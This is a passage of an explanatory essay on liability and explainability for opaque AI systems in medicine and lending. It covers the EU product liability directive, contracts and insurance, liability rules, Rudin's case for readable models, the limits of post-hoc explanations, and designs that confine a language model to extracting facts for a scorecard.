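4. **Show that the defect was a likely cause.** Nobody can say why the tool missed this particular bleed. But if the bleeds are otherwise alike, 15 of every 18 misses on this scanner would not have happened at the usual rate, so there is about an 83% chance that the weakness caused this one.

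The fourth step relies on the directive's most important rule for AI. The court must presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, and the patient shows that it is likely. The directive's introduction gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. The patient doesn't have to explain those workings or how they make the case harder to prove.

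The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that a corrected version of the tool still misses the bleed on the same scan. It can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law rules out this defence. That would be difficult to prove here, because an ordinary test would have revealed that the tool fails on one type of scanner, even if nobody understands why.

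The provider also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist or by pointing to a disclaimer in its contract with the hospital. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

A hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool from a free open model may take on the manufacturer's liability, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The directive also excludes free open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, so the hospital could have no provider to share liability with.

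The directive applies less clearly to a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose. The directive doesn't count information as a product, so it doesn't cover the content of an e-book, for example. A provider could argue that the chatbot's answer is information too. The patient would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. The patient's reading seems better, because the directive explicitly treats AI providers as manufacturers.

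The directive does not help the loan applicant because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, which could have included claims of discrimination by an AI system. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant can still seek compensation under other laws, such as the GDPR.

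### Contracts and insurance

Contracts largely determine how liability is divided between a provider and a deployer. In a January 2024 interview with Stanford Medicine, Mello said that ChatGPT's terms at the time included a warning not to rely on it for decisions affecting a person's safety, including medical ones, and a disclaimer of liability for injuries. Courts have historically not let product makers use such disclaimers to escape liability for personal injury, but they are more willing to enforce limits on liability for financial losses when two businesses have agreed to them.

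Business software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If the bank pays its supplier $60,000 a year and a fault in the model costs the bank $2 million in compensation and legal fees, such a cap would leave the bank with $1.94 million of the loss.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate, because many developers are competing for their business. A hospital could ask for an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses) under which the developer pays for errors in the output and the hospital pays for misuse. Opacity makes it hard to tell errors from misuse. If the loan model misreads a blurred payslip, the provider can blame the bank's phone app for accepting the photograph, and the bank can blame the model for not flagging it as unreadable. The contract should therefore specify what kinds of input the provider has tested and who has to prove the cause of an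 error.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. The bank should also check its professional liability policy, since general liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage and probably wouldn't pay for a wrongful refusal even without an AI exclusion.

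### Three proposals for allocating the loss

Under strict liability, the provider or deployer pays for harm its system causes, whether or not the company was careless. Another option is to shift the burden of proof, so that the company loses unless it shows that it wasn't at fault or didn't cause the harm. A safe harbour would protect companies from liability if they had validated and used the system in an approved way.

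Bathaee argues against strict liability because it would favour large companies that can afford to pay, and because people can't take precautions against effects they can't predict. The first objection has some merit. But some precautions work without predicting individual errors, such as testing a tool on more types of scanner. Buying insurance, which Bathaee gives as an example of what strict liability encourages, requires knowing only the error rate.

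Suppose a company's scan-reading tool injures 20 patients a year, each with losses of $500,000. More testing would cost $4 million a year and halve the injuries, saving patients $5 million. The table uses invented success rates for the patients' claims to show whether the company would have a financial reason to do the extra testing.

| Rule | Claims that succeed | Company pays without the testing | Company pays with it | Saving |
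|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 20% | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Shifted burden of proof | 60% | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability | 100% | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Shifted burden, with a safe harbour for the testing | 60%, or none after testing | $6 million | Nothing | $6 million |

Testing saves the company more than its $4 million cost only under strict liability and the safe harbour. The safe harbour gives the company the strongest reason to test, but the ten patients whom the tool still injures would get nothing from the company. It also works only because the company would otherwise face substantial claims. If the alternative were ordinary negligence, the company would avoid just $2 million in claims and would not spend $4 million on testing. The figures leave out the possibility that a court would treat the lack of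 testing as negligence, which would give the company more reason to test under ordinary negligence.

Two US Senate bills from 2025 took opposite approaches to developer liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil liability for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about how their models work and where they fail. The professionals would remain responsible. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law.

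From the information published under the RISE Act, a doctor might learn that a tool performs poorly on one type of scanner, but not that it has misread a particular scan. Because doctors could not use this information to recognise a bad recommendation, protecting the developer would leave doctors liable for errors that only the developer is in a position to reduce. A safe harbour that depended on tested performance would be better for medical tools, where later scans or surgery often reveal the right answer. Such a safe harbour would be much harder to design for loan refusals, which have no such check.

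## Should opaque models be used where reasons are owed?

Liability rules settle who pays after a model has done harm, but the bank must first decide whether to use an opaque model for loan decisions at all. Most of the well-known arguments about this date from 2018 to 2021 and concern scoring systems and image classifiers, so they need some adjusting for a language model that reads letters.

### The case for readable models only

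Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, instead of building black boxes and then trying to explain them. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data (tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and past convictions).

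Part of the evidence concerns COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis a high risk. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that has only three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences; and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. But COMPAS gives staff many more chances to make a mistake. If they mistype 1% of answers, a form with 130 answers has about a 73% chance of at least one error. Matching COMPAS's accuracy is not a very demanding standard, though, since Rudin notes that nobody had shown it to be more accurate than other models.

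A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to the bank's problem. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize by instead entering a readable model, in which each factor contributes separately, as on a scorecard. Rudin reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

Finding a good readable model can take a lot of computing. One method looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

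share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the penalty for each rule. Here are three invented lists for a lender, with λ set at 0.01:

| Rules | Cases misclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16 |
| 20 | 9% | 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29 |

The method would choose the three-rule list, although the longest list makes the fewest errors. So whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Rudin claims that this loss is usually small in practice.

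Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A limited dataset rarely singles out one best model. The Rashomon set is Rudin's name for all the models that come within a chosen margin of the best. Rudin suspects that this set is often large, in which case it probably contains at least one simple model.

This argument raises a problem for anyone who must give reasons. Two scorecards from the same set might reject the same applicant, one mainly for low savings and the other mainly for a short time in the job. A refusal letter based on either scorecard could accurately report that scorecard's reasons, but the applicant could fairly ask why the bank had chosen that scorecard.

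*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reported, however, that lenders see enough advantage in complex tree ensembles to be unwilling to give them up. Even a small advantage can be worth a lot of money. If a bank makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $10,000 on each default, cutting the default rate from 3.0% to 2.8% would save it $2 million.

Rudin answers that people can improve a model they can read. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

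Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies introducing black boxes to report how accurate readable models are. The stronger rule would probably stop the bank from letting its language model decide. The model's small lead over the scorecard in the invented validation test could easily be chance, and Rudin would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the black box.

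### Letters and scans

The case for readable models is much weaker for text and images. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that readable models are useful where appropriate, but argue that choosing one sometimes means accepting lower accuracy. They would rather face that trade-off openly than hide it behind explanations of a black box.

Rudin offers a partial solution for images. Researchers built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the similarities to choose a species. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ordinary ones the researchers had started from. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a viewer can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether colour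 or texture made them similar.

The grid project's records included free-text repair tickets, and its most accurate models were still simple ones that used a few meaningful factors. The bank could similarly add a row to its scorecard for earlier service with a company in the same group. That would cover this applicant's letter, but not one about a long illness or a strike, unless the bank had added rows for those too. None of Rudin's examples is a readable model that can handle whatever a letter happens to contain.

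### Is a good track record enough?

Medicine provides the best argument for using black boxes that pass their tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies patients' moods. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Some authors conclude that preferring readable medical AI to more accurate systems may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject that conclusion in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

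Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a more exact form, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose a black box calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence would support trusting it:

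- its results agree with known answers and with experimental data;
- the results don't depend on some quirk in how the developers built the model;
- similar methods have a record of success or failure; and
- experts in the field have assessed it.

Durán and Jongsma also object to using a second algorithm to explain the first. The second may be opaque too, so the doctor needs a reason to trust it as well. This is a good objection to explaining black boxes, but it doesn't apply to scorecards, which need no second algorithm.

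The comparison with medicine has limits, because an AI system's reliability can depend on where people use it, while aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment system that was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Such a network could do well in tests at one hospital and badly at another with different equipment.

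*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) recounts a similar case in which the data were accurate. A model trained on pneumonia patients' records learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, because patients with asthma went to hospital earlier and got quicker, more focused treatment. Using the model to decide which patients to send home would have endangered those with asthma.

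Supporters of testing can reply that nobody had tested the model for that decision, and that approval should cover only the exact use tested, as it does for a drug. They are right, but someone still has to notice that the actual use differs from the tested one. The researchers who found the problem concluded that models should be simple enough for experts to inspect what the models have learned.

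A model's track record is least helpful when a bank owes one person reasons for its decision. Unlike a patient, who mostly wants a drug to work, an applicant refused a loan wants to know why, and whether the reason was lawful. If the model predicts repayment well partly because it uses the applicant's neighbourhood, its accuracy doesn't show that the refusal was lawful.

Durán and Jongsma themselves don't think reliability is enough to justify acting. Suppose a system reliably predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both trust the prediction and are trying to be safe, so someone still has to weigh the risks and defend the choice.

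### When explanations mislead

A bank or hospital that wants to keep its black box might add an explanation afterwards. Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn against requiring such explanations in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). The explanation usually comes from a simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs, so its reasons may not be the ones behind the prediction. This leaves the doctor with what they call "ersatz understanding", a false sense of knowing how the system works. Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a very different explanation, even if nothing important has changed.

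They would prefer regulators to demand well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. When they wrote, most AI devices had reached the US market because their makers had shown them to be equivalent to an existing product, usually without a trial. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar view. Explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients, so they recommend rigorously testing the model instead, on data from inside and outside the setting where its developers built it.

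Rudin agrees that such explanations are unreliable but concludes that people should avoid the black box. If an explanatory model matches the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also shows two nearly identical heat maps of one photograph of a Siberian husky. One marks the evidence that it shows a husky, and the other marks the evidence that it shows a flute.

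An approximate explanation can still expose a serious fault. Selbst and Barocas describe a network trained to tell wolves from huskies. The explanation method LIME showed that the network relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background, and anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. If LIME had highlighted the animal's ears, the user would have learned much less, because the network might still have been using the ears badly. Explanations of this kind, like a chain of thought, are therefore more useful for finding faults than for confirming that a model reasons well.

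Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell hoped that counterfactuals would also help people contest decisions, for instance by telling an applicant what level of debt would have led to approval. Selbst and Barocas doubt this. They point out that the three researchers concede that contesting a decision probably requires knowing the logic behind it, and that the trio's one example of a successful challenge involves inaccurate or missing data. Selbst and Barocas think counterfactuals mainly help people get a better result next time, which leaves the applicant to adapt to a rule that may itself be unfair.

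They may underrate the value of correcting data, since knowing the debt threshold could help the applicant catch the mistake about take-home pay. The same counterfactual would do little to help the applicant argue that seven months in a job should count for less.

Even a perfect explanation may not settle whether a rule is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Anyone can understand a hiring rule based on this finding, but it is hard to say whether an employer should use it. They therefore want organisations to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and why. The bank could record why it uses time in the job, which alternatives it tried and whether it tested for the influence of neighbourhood. A court could assess those choices without reading the model.

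### Are people any easier to read?

People also decide for reasons that nobody can inspect. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumptions that AI must be more transparent than people and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. A loan officer can't report what happened in their own brain, and may sincerely cite the applicant's debts when an untidy appearance was the deciding factor. On this view, the amount of explanation a decision needs should depend on the stakes, regardless of whether a person or a machine made it.

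This is a convincing reason not to demand an account of every parameter, which would be no more useful to an applicant than a scan of the loan officer's brain. But the language model may also fail the standard we apply to people, because its written explanation may leave out a factor that decided the result.

Critics of the double-standard argument reply that a court can question people and hold them responsible. The applicant's lawyer can ask the loan officer about the address and compare the answer with how the officer treated other files. An officer who lies under oath risks prosecution, and a careless one may lose their job. If the bank questions the model, it gets more generated text, and the threat of a penalty doesn't make that text more reliable. Questioning an officer has limits too, because one who is unaware of a prejudice will sincerely give a wrong answer.

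A model is easier to test than a loan officer. The bank can run one loan file through the model 100 times with a single fact changed, but an officer would soon recognise the file. Although a person is easier to hold responsible, a bank can combine these advantages by paying for the tests and naming a manager who must answer for the model. Durán and Jongsma similarly note that doctors remain responsible when they use MRI scanners whose inner workings they can't fully explain.

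The bank also has good reason to test the model more strictly than any one officer. Suppose 40 officers each handle 100 applications a year. One prejudiced officer would put 100 applicants at risk, but a model with the same prejudice that replaced all 40 officers would put 4,000 at risk. Because the model's prejudice would affect more people, testing it more strictly isn't a double standard.

### Designs in which the model does not decide

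The bank could avoid much of this dispute by limiting the model to tasks such as extracting facts from the file or drafting a summary, and having a fixed rule or a person make the decision.

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) describes a system of this type for answering questions about company finances. A language model extracts facts from documents into categories fixed in advance, such as revenue or expense, and the system links each one to its source page. Software then selects evidence by set rules, and a language model writes an answer from it. Experts are supposed to review any extracted link with a low confidence score, but Lunyakin did not test that step.

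The test used 145 questions about company filings. The language model got 4.1% right without documents and 10–12% right with evidence, and the new system did no better than an ordinary keyword search. The new system was better at tracing sources. It scored 0.515, about 0.05 more than the keyword search, on a measure that combines the share of cited sources that were right with the share of right sources that were cited. None of its evidence came from the wrong company, compared with 16.8% and 20.2% for two keyword methods.

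A stronger language model would probably answer more questions correctly. Even so, the results show that an answer can be auditable and wrong. A reviewer could trace most of these answers back to a page, but about nine in ten were wrong.

*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the model's work from the fixed rules more strictly. The system splits a task into steps, and each step receives only the information that the plan passes to it. Some steps call a language model, while the others only move or combine data, the same way every time. The system stores every intermediate result, so an auditor can see exactly what each step received.

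The bank could use this to keep the applicant's address away from the step that assesses risk. That would be more reliable than instructing a model to ignore the address, although the employer's letter might still reveal the neighbourhood. The published tests are modest. The system added numbers written in different bases without error and ran its own compiler, the program that turns a plan into executable steps. Guan and colleagues don't claim to make the language model's own steps more readable.

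Now suppose the bank's language model extracts the facts and the scorecard makes the decision. The payslips show both take-home pay and income before tax, and the employer's letter mentions nine years at a sister company. The scorecard gives 45 points for debt payments of 34.4% of income and 65 points for more than five years in a job. The applicant's other three factors add up to 110 points, and the pass mark is 200.

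| Debt payments the model extracts | Time in job the model extracts | Total points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (using take-home pay) | 7 months | 110 + 25 + 20 = 155 | Refuse |
| 34.4% (using income before tax) | 7 months | 110 + 45 + 20 = 175 | Refuse |
| 43% (using take-home pay) | 9 years 7 months | 110 + 25 + 65 = 200 | Approve |
| 34.4% (using income before tax) | 9 years 7 months | 110 + 45 + 65 = 220 | Approve |

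Anyone can follow every row of the scorecard, but the result depends on how the model read the letter. If the model extracted seven months, the refusal letter would correctly name time in the job as a principal reason. It would not mention that the model had also read about the nine years and left them out, and nobody could explain the omission.

A bank clerk can easily check the income figure against the payslips, but small error rates add up. If the model misreads each of five facts in a file 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about one file in 20 contains a mistake. Reviewing only low-confidence items would miss any that the model misreads with high confidence.

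Time in the job is a matter of judgement, but the bank can turn it into a rule. Its policy could state that service at another company in the same group counts. People at the bank would then have decided what counts, and the model would only have to check whether the letter describes such service. The bank could also show applicants the five extracted facts before scoring them. This applicant would probably have noticed both problems, although few people would correct a mistake in their favour.

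This design makes the part that remains opaque much easier to check, but it gives up some of the model's usefulness. A letter that fits none of the bank's categories does not affect the score unless someone refers it to a human underwriter, who should read the letter itself and not just the model's summary.

### Which decisions suit which approach

According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), the field developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements. A black box is fine for these tasks because mistakes do little harm and nobody is owed an explanation. The case for using one in more serious decisions depends heavily on whether anyone can later discover that a decision was wrong, and whether the person affected is entitled to reasons.

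Babic and colleagues contrast two medical examples. In the first, a neural network detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat. They would accept a black box here if it is more accurate, because doctors can test its accuracy and patients mainly want the right diagnosis. In the second, a system predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Here they would use a readable model even if it is somewhat less accurate, because the hospital has to justify putting one patient ahead of another.

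They don't say how much accuracy a hospital should give up to use a readable model. Most people would probably accept one extra death in 10,000 patients for the sake of a fair procedure, but probably not one in 50.

A loan scored from figures is more like the dialysis case. The law requires reasons, the bank can't see what would have happened to the people it refused, and readable models have done well on this kind of data. Here is how the approaches might fit several decisions, with the facts that would change the choice:

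| Decision | Approach that seems to fit | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a loan from figures | Readable model | A large accuracy gap on the bank's own loans, including some it would normally refuse |
| Reading payslips | Language model extracts, with checks by people | An error rate above that of the clerks it replaces |
| Weighing an unusual letter | Human underwriter reads the letter itself | Evidence from repayments that the model judges such letters better |
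| Detecting irregular heartbeats | Tested black box, with a doctor responsible | New equipment or patients, or an equally accurate readable model |
| Allocating dialysis machines | Readable model | A loss of accuracy that would cost many lives |

The bank could collect some of this evidence by lending to a random sample of the applicants its scorecard would refuse and comparing their repayments with the language model's recommendations. If the model was clearly better than the scorecard at identifying who would repay, the bank would have a reason to give it more influence. The bank would still owe each refused applicant the actual reasons, so it would also need a way to find out what the model had relied on in that person's file.
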